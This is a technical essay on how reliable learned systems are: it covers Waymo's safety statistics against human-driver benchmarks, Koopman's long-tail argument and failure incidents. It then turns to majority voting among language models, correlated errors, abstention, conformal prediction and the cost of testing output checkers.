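Waymo's method comes from three papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, all led by Waymo's own safety researchers. Scanlon and colleagues built the human benchmarks from police reports in 2024. Kusano and colleagues then compared them with Waymo's record over its first 7.1 million driverless miles and, in 2025, over 56.7 million. The journal's reviewers checked the method, and Waymo publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, but the company made most of the choices that determine the human benchmarks.

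Waymo raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers because a federal study estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent. The correction doesn't apply to airbag or serious-injury crashes, so it can't explain Waymo's advantage in those categories.

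The human benchmark also gives more weight to crashes in the districts where Waymo drives most. The weighting is reasonable, since busy streets are more dangerous, but the result depends heavily on it. Waymo's injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The claimed reductions differ more, at 90 and 65 percent, mostly because the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

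The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million Waymo miles. For crashes that a person would typically report to the police, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

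The IIHS researchers judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 22 percent of 736 federally reported crashes of automated vehicles. Others might choose a different share, but if Waymo's count rose in proportion to it, Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only at a share of about 70 percent. By city, Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

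Automatic emergency braking seems unlikely to explain most of Waymo's safety advantage. Some critics say it does, because the comparison sets new cars full of sensors against old cars and distracted drivers. But such braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, whereas Waymo's largest gain is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes against 404 expected of human drivers. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo also had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than newer cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92 percent fewer than cars of all ages.

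The objection about distracted and drunk drivers is harder to answer. Nobody knows how many miles drunk people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers on the same streets. Its figures show an improvement on the average driver, and a careful driver might do much better than average.

The comparison also covers a limited range of driving. Waymo excludes freeways because it has driven few miles on them, and the cities in its data get little or no snow. According to Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

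The software also doesn't drive entirely alone. When a car encounters a confusing situation, it can request information from a remote human agent. Waymo says that an outside audit found its cars autonomous by industry standards. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls the arrangement a hybrid of computer and human driver. It fails if the car doesn't detect that it needs help, or if the agent misunderstands the scene, has too little time or control to act, or gives a wrong answer. The crash rates therefore measure the software and its human helpers together, and don't show how many crashes the helpers prevented.

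### Koopman's long-tail argument

Suppose a car has one fault, which causes a dangerous error once in 100,000 miles. Engineers will soon see it, and once they fix it the car is safe. Now suppose the car instead has ten thousand faults, each of which causes an error once in a billion miles. The total error rate is still one in 100,000 miles, but over 100 million miles of testing, each fault has less than a one in ten chance of appearing.

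If every fault that appears gets a perfect fix, the remaining error rate after T miles is

remaining errors per mile = Σ λ × e^(−λT)

where λ is the rate of each fault and the sum covers all of them. In the example, engineers would find and fix about 950 faults, and the car would then make an error once in about 110,000 miles instead of once in 100,000.

In a larger example, Koopman (2018) supposed that there were 100,000 kinds of unsafe surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal 1 percent of them. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that with surprises distributed this way, repeated driving, failing and fixing might never make the cars safe.

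Many rare cases are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign around. Training data may contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs but too few examples of either scene.

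Koopman goes further and defines an edge case as anything underrepresented in the training data, so any mistake by a car without defective equipment is an edge case by definition. This makes the term less useful, because readers can't infer that the causes of mistakes are rare from the fact that they are edge cases.

The long-tail argument is a strong reason to expect slow improvement, but it doesn't show that the error rate is high. Testers can measure the total error rate without identifying any of the faults. However many rare faults Waymo's software contains, together they have caused no more than three serious crashes in 271 million miles. As late as 2022, Liu and Feng wrote in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that human-level safety remained a challenge and that the long tail was a critical bottleneck. On the streets Waymo uses, its cars now appear to be safer than the average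 driver despite the long tail.

### Rare faults in IBM's software

The best-known study of the long tail of faults in conventional software dates from 1984, when Edward Adams of IBM measured how often individual faults in the company's large software products caused failures. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, reports that about 2 percent of the faults caused most of the failures, while a third effectively never caused any. Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, puts the share of very rare faults higher, saying that more than 60 percent were "5000-year" bugs, each appearing on average once in 5,000 years of running.

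According to Littlewood, IBM's systems were still acceptably reliable with many thousands of these faults. Five thousand of them together cause only about one failure a year. A system can therefore have a long tail of rare faults and be reliable, as long as their combined failure rate is low enough.

Adams found that most of the benefit came from removing a few frequent faults early. After that, typical users did better to wait for a fault to cause trouble before fixing it, because fixes introduce new errors. Hatton cites evidence that one correction in seven is faulty. At that rate, repairing a fault that occurs once in a billion miles makes a car less safe on average if a bad repair adds a fault that occurs more often than once in about 140 million miles.

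Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI team for five years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that each further nine of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. He thought the team had gained two or three nines in that time. This is his impression rather than a measurement. If "work" means miles driven, it's optimistic for a heavy tail of rare situations, because each nine then takes many more miles than the last, though a growing fleet also covers those miles faster.

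Waymo's figures allow a rough check. In their first 71.1 million miles, its cars had 34 crashes in which an airbag opened, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million, they had about 46, or 0.23 per million. The rate approximately halved while the total distance almost quadrupled. A power law through these points has an exponent of about 0.36, similar to the learning curves of image classifiers, and implies that a tenfold improvement would take nearly 600 times as many miles. However, two points are very little evidence for a curve, and the mix of cities changed between the two periods. Better software also cannot prevent every crash caused by other drivers.

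### Failures that drew official attention

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Driverless cars very rarely encounter a pedestrian thrown into their path by another car. In its recall report to NHTSA, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. But the second half of the accident was foreseeable, because a person hit by a car may end up underneath it, and the safe response is to stay put.

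Waymo's cars have had trouble with a much more ordinary situation, a stopped school bus. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, and the school district in Austin recorded at least 19 cases of Waymos passing its buses illegally. Waymo changed its software in November and filed a recall covering just over 3,000 cars in December, but the district reported further violations after the software change.

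Traffic law describes this situation in detail, and it occurs every school day, so Waymo almost certainly foresaw it. The difficulty is probably that the scenes vary so much. The bus may be approaching or ahead, its stop arm may be partly hidden, or its lights may have only just started to flash. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report that a school district tried to help train the cars to stop, without success. He speculates that a learned error is hard to correct in modern systems, where one network learns the whole path from camera image to steering.

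Waymo's crash table includes these violations only if someone was hurt. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026, so the 19 cases amount to at least 0.9 per million miles, compared with the city's injury-crash rate of 0.52. A driver who passes stopped school buses may go years without hitting a child, and during that time a record that counts only injuries will look excellent.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service. A single dead traffic light is routine, and Waymo said that its cars passed more than 7,000 of them that day by treating each as a four-way stop. But the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request for confirmation, and so many did so at once that a backlog formed.

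Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and an answer takes a minute, about 8 agents are busy at any moment. If each car asks at six dark junctions an hour, 100 agents are busy. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one that strikes many supposedly independent parts at once. It was foreseeable in a city that plans for earthquakes. Koopman told Yoshida in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* that a fleet in which 98 percent of the cars cope still has 20 in trouble for every thousand. Cars with the same software tend to get stuck at the same time, whereas human drivers react in different ways.

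In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. That may well be true of a driver who was also doing 17, but a cautious driver might have been going more slowly, because children are foreseeable near a school at drop-off time.

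Some Waymos have also got stuck in floodwater. One reader of Koopman's essay observes that for each one that did, several others have probably driven through shallower water unharmed. In aviation, minor incidents like these often outnumber accidents by several orders of magnitude, and investigating them can reveal a fault before it causes serious damage.

### Human drivers or aircraft as the standard

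Waymo's supporters reply that a car only has to be better than the people it replaces. On this view, aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour is irrelevant, and waiting for perfection causes avoidable deaths. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, which found that introducing slightly better cars early could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour if its cars average 25 miles an hour. That is some 300 times the limit for one catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. Aircraft software may not have met that limit in service either. Littlewood cites an after-the-fact estimate of about 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour for each software system in aircraft, though an aircraft accident can kill far more people than a car crash.

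The reply is convincing about the total number of injuries. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, replacing average drivers on the same streets with its cars would prevent most of those drivers' injury crashes. But in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a reduction in total harm as only a starting point. Koopman and Widen add that a company should not shift risk onto vulnerable people, and that its software should not drive in ways that would be negligent in a human. Waymo does well on the first condition, with 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Passing a stopped school bus violates the second, even if the average injury rate is low.

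A second reply is that computers can prepare for rare events in ways people can't, because developers can simulate those events instead of waiting for them to happen. O'Kelly et al. (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-Event Simulation*, applied rare-event sampling to simulated traffic, much as Kim and colleagues did to mathematics questions. On a highway scenario, this was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation and, with 100 processors, 1,000 to 30,000 times faster than driving on real roads. But the method estimated the chance of an accident under an assumed model of normal traffic. A simulator can combine familiar elements in new ways, but it won't produce a pedestrian trapped under the car unless someone has built in that possibility.

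Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replacing one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes that people cause, but the reconstructions can't include accidents that only a computer would have.

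Shared learning is the stronger part of this reply. Fewer than one driver in a hundred will, in a lifetime of 850,000 miles, meet a situation that arises once in 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet now covers about 4 million miles a week, so it would meet that situation roughly twice a year, and Waymo could then send a fix to every car. But the school bus case shows that a fix may not work, and a bad update also reaches every car.

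People can react sensibly to situations they have never met, which partly makes up for their lack of experience. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. He had never met that situation before, but he slowed down because something looked odd. The dog was straining on a leash stretched across his path, too thin for him to see.

The public record supports the claim that Waymo's cars, with remote help and on the city streets where they operate, injure people much less often than average human drivers do. It is much weaker evidence of how reliable the learned models inside them are. At 25 miles an hour, a car that processes 30 images a second processes 4,320 images per mile, so Waymo has fewer than two injury crashes for every ten billion images. Its models almost certainly misread images far more often than that. Most misreadings do no harm because the next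 image, another sensor, a cautious speed or a remote agent makes up for them.

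## Combining several models by voting

Developers can put a question to several language models, or to one model several times, and take the most common answer. If the errors are independent, this can make a very reliable system out of quite unreliable models. In practice, errors are often not independent, and the benefit depends mostly on how many of them the models or repeated runs share.

### Majority votes with independent errors

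Suppose that an odd number of voters, n, answer a question, that each is wrong with probability p, and that their errors are independent. The majority can be wrong only if at least (n + 1)/2 voters are wrong:

majority error = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. With five voters and p = 5 percent, the chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11 percent. Adding the chances that four or five are wrong brings the total to 0.12 percent. The formula pessimistically assumes that all the wrong voters give the same wrong answer.

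| Voters | Errors per million if each voter errs 5% of the time | Errors per million if each voter errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 7,250 | 298 |
| 5 | 1,158 | 9.9 |
| 7 | 194 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 33 | 0.01 |
| 11 | 5.8 | less than 0.001 |
| 13 | 1.0 | less than 0.001 |

On these assumptions, 13 mediocre voters meet six sigma comfortably.

But voting amplifies whichever answer is more likely, right or wrong. If each voter has a 60 percent chance of getting a particular yes-or-no question wrong, a majority vote of 13 will be wrong 77 percent of the time. An average error rate doesn't show whether there are such questions. With 13 votes per question, a model that errs at random on 5 percent of attempts, whatever the question, would make about one error per million questions, while a model that always fails on the same 5 percent of questions would still make 50,000.

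Real models fall in between, like those Kim and colleagues tested on school mathematics. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches the share of inputs for which the model's most likely answer is wrong. Asking one model repeatedly can reach six sigma only if that share is below 3.4 per million.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to each small step of a long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. When leading models of the time wrote out the whole solution themselves, they usually managed five or six disks, and their success rate fell to zero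 beyond that.

The system, called MAKER, uses separate model calls for every move. All of them went to gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model:

1. The software gives the model the rules, a solving method, the previous move and the current position.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The software discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.
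4. Each remaining reply counts as a vote, and the software keeps asking until one answer leads every other by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3.
5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

If the correct answer has only one rival, and each reply is wrong with probability p, then

chance that the wrong answer wins = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 5 percent and k = 3, this leaves 146 errors per million, and the vote takes 3.3 replies on average. A fixed vote of five takes more replies and leaves 1,158 errors per million. The lead rule is more efficient because it takes extra votes only when the count is close. MAKER's replies were wrong about once in a thousand, which would give roughly one wrong move in a billion if the errors were independent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer puzzles need few extra votes per move.

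Splitting the task into single moves is essential. Replies count as votes for the same answer only if they match exactly, and a model that errs on 1 percent of moves almost never gets 1,000 in a row right. By Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula, a million-move task would be more than 10,000 times as expensive if such a model made 1,000 moves per call instead of one.

The system solved the puzzle without error. If the moves count as independent trials, the 3/n bound puts the error rate per move below about 2.9 per million at 95 percent confidence, which is within the six-sigma limit. The evidence about whole puzzles is much weaker because the test included only one. A system with an error rate at that bound would average three errors per puzzle and fail about 95 percent of the time.

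The errors were not fully independent. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times, but a test of this size can't rule out 300 double errors per million. In the full run, independent errors would have made the first two votes both wrong on one or two moves at most. The actual count was much higher, especially when the software tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them. Long replies were also a warning sign. Roughly one in ten of those over about 700 tokens was wrong, and in one of them the model went back and forth about which moves were legal until it ran out of space.

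Move 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. The third peg's list of disks began with 14, at the bottom, and ended with 2, at the top. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. It recorded the new position in two different ways, which split the votes for this mistake between two answers and probably helped the correct answer win.

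### What the puzzle supplied

The prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle: if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move it one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves it in place. Each step therefore had one correct answer, and the prompt contained everything needed to find it. Meyerson and colleagues also knew every correct move in advance, so they could measure the model's error rate and choose k before paying for the full run.

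A short conventional program can follow the same recipe without errors. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can devise one. That is a fair aim, but it limits how far the result applies to other work. Nobody has a recipe that divides medical or legal work into a million steps with one right answer each, when a doctor's notes may leave out the decisive fact and a legal question may have several defensible answers.

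In a smaller experiment, the models had to multiply large numbers, which a pocket calculator does perfectly. They also had to propose how to divide the task into steps and vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and reached a target of 95 percent accuracy with six-digit numbers. An error rate of 5 percent is 50,000 errors per million problems.

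### The Six Sigma Agent

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim to have reached 3.4 errors per million on office work. Their paper is a preprint from Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. The system breaks a job, such as checking an invoice against a contract, into small actions and runs each action five times, using GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. It groups answers with similar meanings, so that "$5M" and "5 million" count as votes for the same answer. If no group has enough votes, it adds more runs, at most four at a time, up to a total of 13.

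According to the paper's results, a single GPT-4o-mini run gets 5 percent of actions wrong, five votes reduce this to 0.11 percent, and expanding contested votes to 13 reduces it to 3.4 per million.

Patel and colleagues never state how many actions they tested. To show a rate of 3.4 per million, they would have needed about 881,000 actions without an error, or 110,000 jobs of eight actions each. They write in an appendix that the error figures "follow directly from the binomial probability formula", which is the formula given above for majority votes. The 3.4 per million therefore appears to come from a calculation that assumes independent errors. The calculation is also wrong, since 13 voters with 5 percent error give 1.0 per million.

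The system's voting procedure would also miss the target, even with independent errors. If it accepts 5–0 and 4–1 votes without further runs, it accepts a wrong answer whenever at least four of the first five runs make the same mistake. That happens about 30 times per million if wrong answers always agree. The rule as written is looser. It accepts any answer with 60 percent of the votes, including a 3–2 majority, and would leave 1,158 errors per million under the same assumption. In the worked examples, however, a 3–2 vote leads to more runs, as does a 4–1 vote in one case.

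Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors. Their formula is

voting error = (1 − ρ) × (voting error if independent) + ρ × p

where ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors. They report a correlation of 0.42 for repeated runs of one model, 0.18 with more random sampling, and about 0.08 for models from different companies. At 0.08 and a base error rate of 5 percent, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million. This is more than 1,000 times the rate they claim.

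They nevertheless say that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99 with 11 voters. This doesn't follow from their formula, because even 11 independent voters make 5.8 errors per million, which misses the target. With 13 voters, the highest tolerable correlation is about 0.00005.

The figure of 4,000 is only one possible result, because the correlation between pairs does not determine how often seven or more of the 13 voters fail together. Suppose 40 percent of the actions are slightly hard, with an error rate of 12.6 percent, and the rest are trivial. The average error rate is then 5 percent, the correlation is 0.08, and the vote produces about 170 errors per million. If instead 1.2 percent of the actions are so hard that each voter fails 60 percent of the time, and the rest have an error rate of 4.3 percent, the average and the correlation are the same, but the vote produces about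 9,600 errors per million.

The paper's data suggest that some actions are much harder than others. If every run had an independent 5 percent chance of error, only 2.3 percent of votes would be as close as 3–2. Patel and colleagues report that about 11 percent were contested, and 14 percent in work on contracts. Voting may well have reduced errors on these tasks, but the paper includes no measurement of how much.

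### Separately written programs

Software engineers had this argument decades earlier about N-version programming, a method first proposed in 1978 in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each output. The idea came from hardware, where spare parts help because parts wear out independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that it isn't obvious that design faults are also independent. The method was expensive and was used mostly in safety-critical systems, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made code cheap enough for people to try it again.

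The best-known test is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

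Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 percent. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 126 tests. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Several students, for example, forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Others compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Some programs failed together even though their faults looked unrelated, because the same unusual inputs triggered both faults.

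Supporters of N-version programming objected that a stricter development process would have prevented most of these faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had not tested their own programs for independence. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a process close to the one the critics recommended, also found that failures were not independent.

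Voting still helped in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs failed about 40 times per million, compared with 700 for the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once per million. In the NASA experiment, voting cut the rate from 6,000 to 200 per million.

Voting among more programs would have done better. No more than eight of the 27 programs ever failed on the same test, so a majority of all 27 was right in every one of the million tests, which is enough to establish six sigma on those inputs. But six of the programs never failed on their own either, so a developer with a million test cases and known answers could have used one of those and discarded the other 26.

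### Wrong answers that language models share

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

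Models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies. This makes it harder to build a good voting system, because the most accurate models tend to add the least diversity. Some of the agreement may arise because one wrong option is more plausible than the others, but voting fails in that case too.

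These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong at the same time. If two of three models are both wrong on 1 percent of questions, and give the same wrong answer in 60 percent of those cases, they outvote a correct third model on 0.6 percent of questions, or 6,000 per million. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that combines these two rates. It is the share of answer pairs with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer.

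Adding more models may not help with the hardest questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. No vote among those models could have answered any of them correctly, so the vote's error rate was at least 1.3 percent. Some of these questions had faulty answer keys, though, which makes the models look worse than they were.

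The problem may persist in newer models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions, and all four got the same six wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. The sample is too small to show that the models agreed more often than chance would predict, but the results don't support treating agreement between different companies' models as proof that an answer is correct.

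### The beta factor and when voting works

Safety engineers expect redundant parts to fail together sometimes. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triplicated system. The simplest way to allow for such common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that strike all its duplicates at once:

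system failure ≈ β × p + (failure probability from independent faults alone)

Suppose either of two valves can shut a pipe, and each fails on 1 percent of demands. If they fail independently, both fail on 0.01 percent of demands. If 5 percent of each valve's failures are shared with the other, perhaps because the same crew fitted both wrongly, shared failures alone occur on 0.05 percent of demands, and the total rate at which both fail is about 0.06 percent. The second valve then reduces the failure rate about 17-fold instead of 100-fold.

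Patel and colleagues' formula for correlated errors has almost the same form, with the correlation in place of β. The first term doesn't depend on the number of voters, so extra voters can't reduce the error rate by more than a factor of 1/β. The table gives the largest β at which an unlimited number of voters could reach six sigma.

| Error rate of one voter | Largest share of errors that all voters may have in common |
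|---|---|
| 5% | 0.007% |
| 1% | 0.034% |
| 0.1% | 0.34% |
| 0.01% | 3.4% |
| 34 per million | 10% |

The experiments give a rough idea of realistic values for β. Dividing the failure rate of three programs voting together by that of a single program gives a β of about 6 percent for Knight and Leveson's programs and 3 percent for NASA's. At those values, voting gains somewhat more than one nine. MAKER's replies were wrong about once in a thousand, and its final moves were wrong fewer than 2.9 times per million, so its β was probably below 0.3 percent. It succeeded because almost all of its errors were random slips.

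The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause makes every voter fail. In Knight and Leveson's tests, most joint failures involved only two or three of the 27 programs, so a larger vote would have improved reliability more than β suggests. The 160 questions that all 37 language models got wrong are closer to this assumption.

Voting is therefore most useful for tasks with short, definite answers on which a model is nearly always right and errs mainly at random. Copying figures from a form or carrying out a known procedure may qualify. Asking the same model again won't correct a misconception, and asking a different model will help only if it hasn't learned the same misconception. Voting also can't recover a fact that is missing from the input. A developer can get an early idea of whether voting will help by putting each test question to the system 20 times. Voting removes errors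 that are scattered across many questions, but it won't correct the answer to a question that the system gets wrong 18 times out of 20.

Such a trial can show that voting is worthwhile. To establish six-sigma reliability, the developer still has to test the complete voting system on about 881,000 cases without an error, and each case requires several model calls instead of one.

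## Independent checks, refusals and restricted operating conditions

Voting can't correct an error that a model makes every time, but a developer can sometimes keep that error from doing damage. The system can refuse doubtful cases, something other than the model can check its output, or a conventional controller can take over when conditions become too difficult. The relevant error rate is then that of the whole system, and the model itself may fall well short of six sigma.

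### Refusing doubtful cases

Abstention helps only if a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier that makes 10,000 errors in a million cases refuses the 100,000 cases in which it is least confident. Its coverage, the share of cases it answers, is then 90 percent. If the refused cases contain 95 percent of the errors, 500 errors remain among 900,000 answers, or 556 per million. To reach six sigma at the same coverage, the refused cases would have to contain 99.97 percent of the errors, leaving only about three among the answers.

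*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a way to give a statistical guarantee for a network that declines to answer when its confidence is low. The developer chooses a maximum error rate and runs the trained network on fresh labeled examples. The method uses the results to set the confidence threshold for answering, so that the upper confidence bound on the error rate among answered examples stays below the maximum. On ImageNet, the method guaranteed an error rate of at most 2 percent, with 99.9 percent probability, while the network answered almost 60 percent of the images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

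A 2 percent error rate is still 20,000 errors per million, and the method needs as much data as any other test. A six-sigma guarantee at 99.9 percent confidence would take about 2 million answered examples with no errors. If the system answers 60 percent of examples, that means about 3.4 million labeled examples.

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a single one:

1. Run the trained classifier on labeled examples that it has not seen, and record the probability it gives to each correct label.
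2. Find the cutoff below which only a small share α of these probabilities fall, with a slight correction for the size of the sample.
3. For each new input, list every label whose probability reaches the cutoff.

The list then contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. The National Academies illustrate this with 99 percent lists for three increasingly difficult photographs of a fox squirrel, and all three lists include "fox squirrel". If a system answered only when its list had a single label, it would give wrong answers on at most a fraction α of all inputs.

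For α to be 3.4 per million, the method needs at least 294,000 labeled examples. With fewer, the list has to include every label. The minimum is a third of the 881,000 error-free cases that an ordinary six-sigma test requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the samples a developer might have drawn. A developer with an unlucky sample gets a higher error rate without knowing it.

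The guarantee also applies only to the average over all inputs. If 5 percent of images come from night driving, lists that are right 99.9 percent of the time by day and 82 percent of the time at night still meet a 99 percent guarantee.

Both methods assume that future inputs resemble the labeled examples. The National Academies therefore want developers to calibrate confidence on the conditions a system meets after release. A car can do this continually, because its sensors record where a pedestrian went within seconds of its prediction. For a cancer-screening system, the outcome may not be known for two years. The National Academies add that calibration needs comparatively little data. That is true of methods that adjust one or two numbers to match average confidence to average accuracy, but a small sample can't show that a model is right 99.9997 percent of the time when it reports that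 level of confidence.

A model's confidence is least trustworthy on unfamiliar inputs, so the National Academies recommend that each learned component have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input differs from the known kinds. But a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. If a novel object differs in some other way, the network may represent it the same way as a familiar one, and the detector will then miss it.

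If unfamiliar inputs cause 500 errors per million, a detector that caught about 99.3 percent of those errors would bring the rate down to the six-sigma limit. But testers can measure the detector only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of. Their estimate is reliable only if those inputs represent the ones the system will meet in use, and the Academies acknowledge that nobody can check this beforehand.

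The evidence on whether language models know when they are wrong is mixed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, but these predictions were worse on new kinds of task. More recently, Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' confidence was almost useless for judging whether they had got an individual customer-service task right.

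OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions chosen to be hard:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

The newer model declined half the questions but gave almost as many right answers as the older one, so it evidently tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. More than half of the answers it gave were still wrong.

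Refused cases also have to go somewhere:

total error = coverage × error in answers + (1 − coverage) × error of the fallback

If a person handles the tenth of cases that the system refuses and gets 1 percent of them wrong, those mistakes alone add 1,000 errors per million cases. Refusal is safest when the fallback can gather more information, for example by taking a second photograph.

### How good a checker has to be

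A checker examines each output and blocks the ones it judges wrong. If the model errs with probability p and the checker misses a share m of its errors, then

errors that get through = p × m

A model that errs 1 percent of the time makes 10,000 errors per million outputs. If a checker is to let through no more than 3.4 of them, it can miss at most one in about 2,900. By the 3/n bound, showing this at 95 percent confidence requires the checker to catch about 8,800 errors without missing any. The model makes that many errors in about 880,000 outputs, so testing the checker takes as many outputs as testing the whole system.

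A better model doesn't reduce the number of outputs needed to test the checker. If the model's error rate is 0.1 percent, the checker is allowed to miss one error in 290, and catching 880 errors without a miss is enough to show that it meets this limit. But the model has to produce about 880,000 outputs to make that many errors.

Testers can save effort by introducing errors on purpose, provided these resemble the model's own. Changing digits at random on invoices tests whether a checker catches wrong digits, but not whether it catches the model reading the wrong invoice. The model's real errors are often plausible, and a checker trained on similar data may accept them, which is the same common-cause problem that limits voting.

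Public tests of automatic checkers are too small to show whether the checkers reach six-sigma reliability. *ProcessBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find the first mistake in worked solutions to mathematics problems. It has 3,400 solutions, some without any mistake. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a miss rate of one in 1,100, and the models in the original test were far from perfect.

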